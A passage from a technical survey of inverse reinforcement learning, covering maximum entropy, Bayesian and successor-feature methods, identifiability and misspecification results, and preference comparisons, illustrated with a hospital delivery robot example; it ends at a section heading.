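Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers w are the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. With only two paths, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The learner then looks for the w that makes the demonstrations most probable. Their average log probability is w · f̂ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

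```
f̂ − Σ p(ζ) f(ζ)  =  expert's feature totals − learner's feature totals
```

If the learner's model saves less time than the porter does, the learner raises the weight on time. Every local maximum of the objective is a global maximum, so small steps in this direction lead to the best fit, where the totals match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. This learner accumulates the shortfalls, so its weights can settle, whereas the projection method used the current shortfall as the weights.

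A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination. For each state, they compute the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from that state to the destination. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass from the start then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which determines the learner's feature totals.

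In the delivery robot example, the four policies can be treated as four paths, with the porter always demonstrating C, at (4, 4). Only w = (0, 0) makes C optimal, but maximum entropy sets both weights to about 0.069. The weights are equal by symmetry, and matching C's totals on average requires exp(10w) = 2, where w is their shared value. The model then predicts A and B on 30% of runs each, C on 26% and D on 15%. It therefore represents a porter who chose C every time as someone with weak preferences acting almost at random.

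If a porter always demonstrates A, larger weights always make A more probable, so no finite weights fit best. Learners usually add a penalty on large weights, and this penalty affects which direction in the 135-degree fan they return.

The method must also change when actions have random outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the randomness in the agent's choices and the randomness in the environment. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain results, such as taking an unreliable lift. Ziebart's later version maximises causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in each choice given what the agent knew at the time.

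### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They modeled the road network as more than 300,000 states, one per road segment, with 900,000 transitions between them. Twenty-two features measured a route's miles by road class, speed and number of lanes, and counted its turns by type. The researchers split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. They used a single weight vector for all trips, though each trip had its own destination.

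Given the start and end of a held-out trip, each model predicted the route:

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
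| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning seeks weights that make the demonstrated route better than all others by a clear margin, which is hard when drivers are inconsistent. In the action-based model, the driver chooses randomly at each junction, with a higher probability of taking turns that lead to better routes. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Maximum entropy gives each route a third of the probability. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The split can be different on the return trip.

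Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap in log probability means it gave a typical real route nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did. The gains in route matching were smaller, about one percentage point of distance over the best alternative, and simply predicting the fastest route already got 72% right. The study is good evidence that the weights predict where drivers go, but nobody knew the drivers' real weights to compare them with. Even the units were a convention, since Ziebart and colleagues expressed the costs in seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. On that scale, each extra road segment added 1.4 seconds to a route's cost.

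### Keeping a distribution over rewards

A single weight vector hides how many others would fit nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep a probability for every reward function. They start from a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before any demonstration, and update it with a model of the expert's choices:

```
P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ over actions b of exp(α Q*(s, b; R))
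```

Q*(s, a; R) is the most value the expert could still collect under reward R after taking action a in state s. The number α measures confidence in the expert. The expert acts at random when α is 0 and almost always picks the best action when α is large. This is the action-based model from the taxi study. By Bayes' theorem, the updated probability of a reward is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of all the observed actions under that reward.

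Ramachandran and Amir showed that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero. The tie-breakers that Ng and Russell added for convenience therefore amount to a belief about what people want.

The prior matters a great deal when the demonstrations only loosely constrain the weights. Suppose the porter demonstrates A, α is very large, and all directions of w are equally plausible beforehand. The updated distribution spreads evenly over the 135-degree fan, and the average weight vector is about (0.72, −0.30), which implies that the porter wants the robot close to people. If the prior instead assumes that both weights are positive, the average becomes (0.90, 0.37). The demonstration is the same in both cases, so the sign of the second weight comes entirely from the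 prior.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimizes its expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward under its posterior, because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward. But two learners with the same demonstrations can act differently in a new environment if they started from different priors.

Computing the average exactly is hard, so Ramachandran and Amir sample rewards with a random walk called PolicyWalk. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the new reward explains the demonstrations. It keeps the current optimal policy in memory, since a small change in reward usually requires only a small change to the policy. The method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, where the demonstrators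 were good but not optimal. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian methods had so far worked only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced another sampler, ValueWalk, and tested it on several control tasks.

### When the weights are identifiable

An expert who sometimes picks worse options can reveal more about the weights than one who always picks the best, whose choices give only inequalities. For example, if the porter follows the maximum-entropy model and takes A twice as often as B, the weights satisfy the equation 10(w₁ − w₂) = log 2.

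Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains unknown even with unlimited data from such an expert. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness of strength λ, and so takes every action with some probability. The rewards that fit the expert's policy π are exactly

```
R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)
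```

T gives the transition probabilities, and v can be any function of the state. The terms in v are a potential shaping, so demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to infer, but demonstrations provide only 300 independent action probabilities. The 100 undetermined numbers are the values of v.

Cao and colleagues showed that a second expert can determine what one expert's demonstrations leave open, if the second has the same reward but a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gave a condition for "sufficiently different" that a computer can check. Each expert gives a formula for the same reward with its own unknown v. Setting two experts' formulas equal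 gives linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to an added constant if and only if the rank of this system, the number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1. On a 100-cell grid, two experts with movement noise of 0.4 and 0.2 were enough.

Some rewards cannot be identified from demonstrations, however many experts provide them. Suppose the porter dislikes days with many visitors, and the robot has no effect on how many come. This dislike lowers the value of every policy equally, so it never affects behaviour. Rolland and colleagues proved that the full reward is never identifiable when the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else.

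A linear reward makes the problem easier. Let Fₐ be the table of features for action a, with one row per state and d columns. Rolland and colleagues add the requirement that the reward equals Fₐw:

```
for every action a:

(I − γ₁T₁ₐ) v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂ₐ) v₂ = λ log π₂(a) − λ log π₁(a)
(I − γ₁T₁ₐ) v₁ − Fₐ w           = −λ log π₁(a)
```

There are now 2|S| + d unknowns. If the rank is also 2|S| + d, the data determine w exactly, including its scale (for a known λ). If some weighted sum of the features is constant, the data can't determine that constant, and the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1. The theorem also assumes that no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

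Rolland and colleagues illustrated this with a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. With two experts and no assumption about features, the rank was 552, below the required 799. When they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the rank became 803, exactly 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

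Having fewer features makes the weights easier to determine because fewer changes to the reward can go undetected. The learner can miss a change only if it acts as a potential shaping in every observed environment, and most potential shapings are not weighted sums of three given features. For the same reason, even a single expert can be enough to determine the weights, provided no weighted sum of the features is itself a potential shaping.

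But this certainty depends on the assumption that the feature list is right. If the robot's distance feature is removed and the porter chooses A again, the only feasible nonzero weights are positive weights on time, so the range of feasible directions shrinks from 135 degrees to a single direction. The learner gets an unambiguous answer that ignores distance, although the porter has revealed nothing new. The rank condition tests whether only one weight vector fits, but it can't test whether the listed features can express the true reward.

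The result also depends on how the expert randomises. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that identification up to shaping follows from the entropy bonus and can fail with other bonuses or when the expert obeys safety constraints. If a hospital rule keeps the porter a metre from patients, a learner that doesn't know the rule may infer that the porter values the distance.

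### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Real people don't follow any of these models exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically instead of exponentially and are often sensitive to risk. One response is to learn the person's decision rule along with the reward. But behaviour alone can't distinguish a porter who maximises w · μ from one who minimises −w · μ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that preferring the simplest combination of decision rule and reward doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity.

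In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate study how much error results when a learner assumes the wrong rule for how a person acts. The person has a true reward R* and acts by a rule g, while the learner assumes a rule f and looks for a reward that would produce the same behaviour under f. The error is the distance between that reward and R*. The distance they use is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and near 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated.

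For the two standard models of noisy behaviour, a mistake in the learner's model is harmless exactly when the person acts as the model would act under a reward close to the person's own. Misjudging how noisy the person's behaviour is meets this condition, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) established. Doubling the noise parameter α has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the reward, so the learner gets only the scale of the reward wrong.

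A slight error in the observed frequencies can also reverse the learner's conclusion. In the maximum-entropy model, the weights (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) describe people with opposite wishes, yet the robot blocks the doorway on 23% of runs with the first weights and 27% with the second. The frequencies of the other policies differ even less. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour that allows all rewards of a given size can rule out large errors of this kind.

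Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, so the inferred reward may be no better than an unrelated one. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.90 and the truth is 0.91. If the reward includes a potential shaping of size 1,000 built with 0.90, the learner can't detect it, because the shaping cancels under the assumed discount factor. Under the true one, it leaves a penalty of 10 each time the person enters a state where Φ is 1. A larger shaping would leave a larger penalty, however close the two discount factors were. Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect. If the learner assumes an action has two equally likely outcomes, a reward of +k on one and −k on the other averages to zero. If the true chances are 51% and 49%, it averages to 0.02k.

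These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and one bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. A porter is unlikely to have a shaping term a hundred times larger than any real concern. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the allowed rewards might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward stays within the limits. Using a short list of features with bounded weights would exclude many of the extreme shapings, but it would not help with the robot's near-zero weights, which already use only two features. Some empirical evidence also supports a less pessimistic view. Skalse and Abate report that in 2021 Chan and colleagues found large errors from wrong models of people, but that the errors fell as the models improved.

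### Demonstrators who are never optimal

Maximum entropy and Bayesian inference handle imperfect people by assuming a particular pattern of mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how much each demonstrator loses. If demonstrator k falls short of the best policy by at most εₖ, every feasible reward must satisfy, for every policy π,

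```
w · μ(π) − w · μₖ ≤ εₖ
```

The constraints are linear, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy them for all demonstrators, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it. The original result is for general rewards, and this is the linear case.

When the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the best policy is worth ten times the larger weight, and C, the policy the porter demonstrates, is always worth 4. If C is worth at most 2 less than the best policy, neither weight can exceed 0.6, so w₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If a colleague also demonstrates A, and A is worth at most 1 less than the best policy, w₁ must be at least 0.45. Together, the two demonstrations narrow w₁ to between 0.45 and 0.6, even though neither demonstrator needs to be optimal.

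Kim and colleagues prove that the demonstrators can all be far from optimal, as long as their mistakes differ enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method pools the data and assigns high reward to frequent behavior, and nearly all demonstrators ignored any given portal.

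They found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model to judge chains of calls to five arithmetic tools, using demonstrations from five demonstrators who each knew one tool. With their method, the model preferred the correct answer to a slightly wrong one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The method needs the limits εₖ, though, and in practice someone has to guess them. For the porter who demonstrates C, a limit of 6 allows every nonnegative weight vector, a limit of 1 allows only (0.5, 0.5), and a limit of 0.5 allows none. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs on held-out data.

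## Inferring weights with successor features

Most of the methods described so far need hand-chosen features, and many also need the transition probabilities. A robot that navigates by camera usually has neither. Successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted feature totals that follow a given state and action. A learner can estimate these totals from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. Some methods also learn the features along with the weights, which makes the weights much harder to interpret.

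### Learning ψ by temporal differences

Temporal-difference learning takes the equation that links ψ at one step to ψ at the next and turns it into an update. Each time the robot takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and chooses a′ there, it moves its estimate a small step η towards what the equation implies:

```
ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + η [ φ(s) + γ ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ]
```

Suppose the delivery robot's estimate for turning left at a junction is (5, 3), in units of time saved and distance kept. The junction has features (1, 0.5), and the estimate for the next state and action is (4, 4). With γ = 0.9, the equation gives (1 + 3.6, 0.5 + 3.6) = (4.6, 4.1). If η is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to (4.96, 3.11). The robot can make this update before it finishes the run.

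This update does not use the weights, so the same estimates work for every w. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) proves an error bound that holds for all weights at once, so one can choose the weights after collecting the data. The bound on the value error grows with the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

One dot product gives the value of an old policy under new weights, but the old policy may be a poor choice for them. Barreto and colleagues' remedy is generalised policy improvement, which scores each action by the best value that any known policy would achieve after it. Suppose the robot has learned a hurried policy and a careful one, and the new weights are (0.5, 0.5):

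| Action at the junction | ψ, hurried policy | ψ, careful policy | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (8, 1) | (2, 5) | 4.5 |
| Right | (6, 2) | (3, 8) | 5.5 |

The robot turns right. If it chooses this way in every state, and its estimates are accurate, it does at least as well as either old policy. It may still do worse than the best policy for the new weights.

### Inverse temporal-difference learning

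In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) used successor features to learn from several demonstrators with different goals. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that can observe many other drivers but has no access to their destinations or driving preferences. The recordings contain states, actions and a label for each demonstrator, but no rewards. They assume that every demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the same features φ, with a separate weight vector wᵏ for each demonstrator k. They train neural networks to represent φ and each demonstrator's successor features ψᵏ, and fit the weights in the same training process.

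The method models each demonstrator's choices with a softmax, much as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does:

```
πᵏ(a | s) = exp(ψᵏ(s, a) · wᵏ) / Σ over actions b of exp(ψᵏ(s, b) · wᵏ)
```

The product ψᵏ · wᵏ is the value of an action to demonstrator k, and the model treats higher-value actions as more likely. It has no separate parameter for how reliable the demonstrator is. The direction of wᵏ indicates the demonstrator's goal, and its length can capture how consistently the demonstrator pursues that goal.

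Training alternates between two losses. The behavioural-cloning loss is the average of −log πᵏ(a | s) over the recorded actions, and reducing it adjusts ψᵏ and wᵏ until the model predicts those actions well. So far, ψᵏ is just a list of numbers that predicts actions, and nothing makes it the running total of any features. The inverse temporal-difference loss adds that connection:

```
‖ ψᵏ(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γ ψᵏ(s′, a′) ‖
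```

Ordinary temporal-difference learning computes ψ from φ, but here the learner has a ψ that explains the actions and looks for a φ that would produce it. If ψ is (4.6, 4.1) at the junction and (4, 4) one step later, the junction's features must be (4.6 − 3.6, 4.1 − 3.6) = (1, 0.5), which reverses the earlier calculation. Minimizing the loss also adjusts each ψᵏ, because a single φ has to fit all the demonstrators. The inferred reward of demonstrator k is then φ(s, a) · wᵏ. The learner needs only the recordings and never has to act in the environment.

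Sharing φ restricts the possible rewards only when there are more demonstrators than features. Three features can fit any three demonstrators, because each feature could be one demonstrator's entire reward. With ten demonstrators and three features, the features have to capture something that several demonstrators' rewards have in common.

Filos and colleagues prove that if both losses reach their minimum, the method recovers each demonstrator's reward up to scale and potential shaping. The proof uses the fact that a softmax depends only on differences between actions. Action values of 7 and 4 produce the same choices as 107 and 104, so behavioural cloning can't detect an amount F(s) added to every action in a state. If Qᵏ is the true value of an action and ν measures how randomly the demonstrator chooses, then

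```
ψᵏ(s, a) · wᵏ = Qᵏ(s, a) / ν + F(s)
```

Subtracting γ times the same expression at the next step leaves the inferred reward:

```
φ(s, a) · wᵏ = rᵏ(s, a) / ν + F(s) − γ F(s′)
```

The terms in F are a potential shaping and can differ from one demonstrator to another. Cao and colleagues found the same ambiguity for a single expert, and learning the features doesn't remove it. The theorem also concerns only the product of φ and wᵏ, so it doesn't determine either one separately.

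### Coins, traffic and fruit

Filos and colleagues tested the inferred rewards in three simulated environments. In CoinGrid, a 7 by 7 grid, agents collect coloured coins. In Roundabout, cars enter a roundabout and leave by different exits. FruitBot comes from ProcGen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels, and the agent has to steer around obstacles and collect fruit using only the screen image. For each environment, Filos and colleagues trained a new agent on the inferred reward and measured its true return. A score of 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward:

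| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Inverse temporal-difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

SQIL rewards the learner for doing what the expert did, and GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's and uses it as a reward. The rewards inferred by inverse temporal-difference learning gave the best results in the traffic and grid environments. In FruitBot, all four methods did badly, and the differences between inverse temporal-difference learning and the other three are within the error of three runs.

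The full method, ΨΦ-learning (pronounced "Sci-Fi"), adds a learner with its own task. The learner observes its own rewards and finds its weights by least squares, using the features it shares with the demonstrators. It then applies generalised policy improvement to their successor features and its own, so it can adopt a demonstrator's behaviour whenever that looks useful. On a simulated highway where the other drivers had varied preferences, ΨΦ-learning learned faster than all the alternatives. When the other cars stood still, which made them useless as examples, it did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, while pure imitation did poorly.

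The learner also changed its weights quickly in CoinGrid. Without any practice, it scored 0.2 on tasks that rewarded one colour and penalised the other, and −0.4 on a task that penalised both. After one episode, it scored the maximum of 1 on all of them. SQIL had made no progress after one episode but had caught up by episode 100. Practice on the learner's own tasks also improved its model of other agents. In Roundabout, behavioural cloning predicted their actions on held-out recordings with just over 80% accuracy, as did inverse temporal-difference learning alone. The full method reached about 95%.

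A theorem bounds how much value the learner can lose by using the demonstrators' policies on a new task. The bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest demonstrator's, and with the errors in the learned features and successor features. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the maximum possible value is 10, and an error of 0.01 in the features' fit to the rewards can reduce the learner's value by up to 2.4. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the features fit the rewards very closely.

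### Features from earlier tasks

Inverse temporal-difference learning has to learn the features, the weights and the demonstrators' policies at the same time. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, separated these problems. Their method, BASIS, first trains an agent on several tasks whose rewards it can observe. The tasks share one environment and one φ, but each has its own weights. The agent adjusts φ and the weights until φ · w predicts the observed rewards, and it learns ψ by temporal differences.

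Next, BASIS receives demonstrations from someone whose goal was not among these tasks. It starts with the φ and ψ it has already learned and initializes the new w to the average of the earlier tasks' weights. It then fits ψ and w to the demonstrations, keeping φ fixed, with the same two kinds of loss that Filos and colleagues use. The earlier tasks act as a kind of prior about what someone in this environment might want.

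In a fruit-picking grid, each practice task rewarded one type of fruit. The demonstrator had a mixed preference new to the agent, 80% for red fruit, 20% for orange and none for green. After 10,000 demonstrations, BASIS earned 15 less than the demonstrator, who scored 40. The gap is large, but all three comparison methods did worse, and BASIS beat their final results with less than a third of the demonstrations. The results were similar on a simulated highway and a roundabout. When a highway demonstrator preferred the left lane, BASIS chose that lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method.

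Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how well the methods predicted the true rewards, which is harder than copying behaviour. BASIS had the lowest error in all three environments. On the highway, it did better with one demonstration than the other methods did with any number tested.

Removing parts of the method gave more mixed results. Without practice tasks, successor features matched or beat all three comparison methods in the fruit and highway environments but did poorly on the roundabout, where practice tasks without successor features beat two of the three. The practice tasks seem to matter most when the environment is complicated. Abdulhai and colleagues name the need to design these tasks as the method's main limitation, since the tasks must be relevant to what the demonstrator wants. If every practice task had ignored noise, the features might not represent it.

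### Successor Feature Matching

BASIS and inverse temporal-difference learning both look for weights that explain a demonstrator's choices. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, instead use weights only to steer the learner towards the expert. Their weights are the normalised difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of the learner's current policy:

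```
w = (μ_E − μ(π)) / ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂
```

This weight vector gives the expert the largest advantage over the learner of any vector of length 1. Apart from the scaling, the projection version of the original matching algorithm used the same formula. For each new w, Jain and colleagues take one small step to improve the policy, using ψ · w as the value of each action, rather than solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. They then recompute w. They estimate μ(π) from stored experience, including that from older policies, so the learner doesn't need fresh runs for every step.

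As in the projection method, these weights reflect the current gap between the expert's and the robot's feature expectations, so they can badly misrepresent what the expert wants. Suppose the porter's feature expectations are (4, 4) and the robot currently hurries through the crowd, at (10, 0). The difference is (−6, 4), which gives w = (−0.83, 0.55). The first weight is negative because the robot saves more time than the porter does, not because the porter dislikes saving time. If the robot improves to (4.1, 4), the weights become (−1, 0), although the two now behave almost identically. When their feature expectations match exactly, the formula divides zero by zero and the weights are undefined.

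The method is good at imitation. Jain and colleagues tested it on ten simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using bodies that included a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a running cheetah. For each task, the learner received the states, but not the actions, from one demonstration by a trained agent, and then practised for a million steps. Averaged over ten random seeds, its mean normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors'. These included behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, both of which were given the expert's actions. The method also did nearly as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas the competing methods that learn from states alone did worse.

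The learner trained its features during the same practice, and Jain and colleagues compared six kinds:

| Features | How the network learns them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | Predicts the next state from the current state and action | Best overall |
| Inverse dynamics | Predicts the action that connects two states | Similar for the walker and cheetah, poor for the four-legged robot |
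| Hilbert | Makes distances between features reflect the number of steps between states | Also poor for the four-legged robot |
| Autoencoder | Compresses a state and reconstructs it | Good, but behind forward dynamics |
| Adversarial | Separates the learner's states from the expert's | Good, but needs extra techniques to keep training stable |
| Random | Does not train | Good only for the four-legged robot |

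The best features came from predicting how the body moves, without any information about the expert's goal. Good imitation evidently doesn't require features that correspond to anything the expert cares about.

### Imitation with pre-trained behaviour models

More recent work does most of the learning before any demonstrations are given. A behaviour foundation model trains on a large set of exploratory recordings without rewards. It learns features, a policy for every possible weight vector, and those policies' successor features. The weight vector is usually called z, or the "task vector". To imitate someone, the learner only has to find a suitable z.

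Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, compared several ways of finding z from a single demonstration. They scored each by the imitator's return as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over tasks. The simplest way, averaging the model's features over the states the expert visited, scored 68.8% and took less than five seconds. Adjusting z until the expert's actions became likely scored 68.2% and took a minute. Feature matching scored 50.9%. Of the conventional methods they tested that weren't based on goal states, TD3-IL did best, scoring 70%, but it needed about seven hours per demonstration.

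The simplest method is equivalent to rewarding the agent for being in the states that the expert visited, with larger rewards for states that are rare in the training data. This is a crude way to infer what someone wants. If a porter walks through a lobby to reach a ward, the method rewards being in the lobby as well as the ward. The resulting z is useful for retrieving similar behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish the porter's goal from the route.

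To match features, Pirotta and colleagues compare the feature totals from each state along the demonstration. Averages over starting states can hide differences, as with the delivery robot that was too hasty in one ward and too cautious in another.

Several recent papers improve how the learner chooses z. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, choose the z that performs best when an imagined opponent changes the environment within set limits. They inferred z from four demonstrations per task, then changed properties such as body mass and friction. As the changes grew, the ordinary method's performance fell fastest. Their two robust versions took 5 and 10 minutes per task, compared with 1 minute for the ordinary method and more than five hours for robust methods without pre-training. The demonstrations came from a pre-trained behaviour model,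 which probably made them easier to match than a person's would be.

Finding good weights can be difficult even when the learner knows the reward. The usual approach is least squares, which picks the z that minimises the average squared difference between φ · z and the true reward. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that this can rank states in the wrong order when the features can't express the reward exactly. For example, suppose a model has a single feature. Nine ordinary states have a feature value of 1 and a reward of 0.2, and one goal state has a feature value of 0.5 and a reward of 1. Least squares gives a weight of about 0.25, which predicts half as much reward for the goal state as for an ordinary one. A weight of −1 predicts the rewards far less accurately but ranks the goal state first.

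Tu and colleagues start from the least-squares solution and adjust z to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for moving too far. This improved average success in a set of navigation and manipulation tasks for all five kinds of learned features they tried. It also improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with dense rewards. With one kind of feature, success in a medium-sized maze rose from 48% to 67%, but with another, success in a large maze fell from 52% to 46%.

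*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes a related problem, "reward blurring", in which fitting a reward to a fixed set of learned features loses spatial detail. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) correct such errors by letting the agent practise the new task and adjusting only z. This practice requires a reward signal, which a learner with only demonstrations doesn't have.

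### What a weight on a learned feature means

When someone chooses "distance to the nearest person" as a feature, a positive weight on it has a plain meaning. A learned feature has no such label, and the learner could have chosen different features that work equally well. Let Q be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Rotating the features and the weights together leaves every reward unchanged:

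```
(Q φ(s)) · (Q w) = φ(s) · w
```

Take a person whose weights on time and distance are (0.7, 0.3). A rotation can produce these two features instead:

```
u₁ = 0.92 φ₁ + 0.39 φ₂
u₂ = −0.39 φ₁ + 0.92 φ₂
```

The weights are now (0.76, 0), but every state has the same reward as before, so the zero doesn't show that the person ignores one of two things. Another person, whose weights on the original features are (0.3, 0.7), would have weights of about (0.55, 0.53) on the new ones. Demonstrations can't show which set of features and weights is right, because both predict the same behaviour.

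Rescaling the features, like rotating them, leaves the reward unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. For example, a feature can be multiplied by ten and its weight divided by ten, so a large weight doesn't mean that a learned feature is important. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) relies on this kind of rescaling for weights that describe how an environment behaves. Rescaling individual features also changes the angles between different people's weight vectors, so how similar two people appear can depend on how the network happened to scale its features. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, add that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, which is another source of ambiguity in task vectors.

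Filos and colleagues tried to make the features easier to interpret by penalising the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which changes when the features are rotated. If each demonstrator wants only one colour of coin, the sum is smallest when each colour has its own feature. In CoinGrid, one learned feature responded most strongly to red coins, another to green and a third to yellow. A fourth feature also responded to yellow, so no single weight measured how much an agent wanted yellow coins. The penalty can also hide distinctions between the things a person values. For the person who values both time and distance, combining them into a single feature lowers the sum from 1 to 0.76. With only one demonstrator, the penalty therefore favours a feature equal to that person's whole reward.

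Another way to interpret the weights in BASIS is to compare them with those of its practice tasks, whose rewards are known. If a demonstrator's weights equal 0.8 times the weights of the red-fruit task plus 0.2 times those of the orange-fruit task, the inferred reward is the same mixture of the two tasks' rewards. Rotating or rescaling the features doesn't change the 0.8 and 0.2, as long as the practice tasks' weight vectors are linearly independent. This only works for preferences that are mixtures of the practice tasks.

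Without reference tasks, comparing the values of whole behaviours is safer than reading individual weights. To check whether an inferred reward includes keeping a distance from people, a hospital could compare two routes that start at the same point and take the same time, one of which passes closer to patients. Rotation and rescaling leave both values unchanged, and potential shaping changes both by the same amount, so the difference between the values doesn't depend on which features the network learned.

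## Learning the weights from comparisons

Comparisons between two routes can be used to infer a reward as well as to test one. A hospital shows the porter two routes and asks which is better, and the learner infers which weights would explain the answer. People can often judge behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot arm with many joints. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, add that people's preferences about robots tend to differ from their own demonstrations.

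Each answer carries little information, though. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, notes that a choice between a car that speeds up at a junction and one that slows down provides at most one bit. Much of the research is therefore about which questions to ask.

### From an answer to a half-space

Suppose the porter watches two runs of the delivery robot. One has feature totals (10, 0), like policy A, and the other has totals (0, 10), like policy B. The porter prefers the first. If the porter always picks the option with the higher reward, then

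```
w · (10, 0) > w · (0, 10)
w · (10, −10) > 0              so  w₁ > w₂
```

Let Δ be the feature totals of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other. Each comparison implies that w · Δ > 0, which rules out every weight vector on one side of a plane through the origin. Δ is perpendicular to this plane and points into the half-space that remains.

With two features, one answer leaves 180 of the 360 degrees of possible directions. A demonstration of A left only 135 degrees, because it implied that A was at least as good as B, C and D. But the learner can ask about options that nobody would demonstrate. A porter who likes A best would never show the robot C or D, whose totals are (4, 4) and (0, 0). If the porter says that C is better than D, then w₁ + w₂ > 0, and only 90 of the 135 degrees remain.

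### Allowing for mistakes

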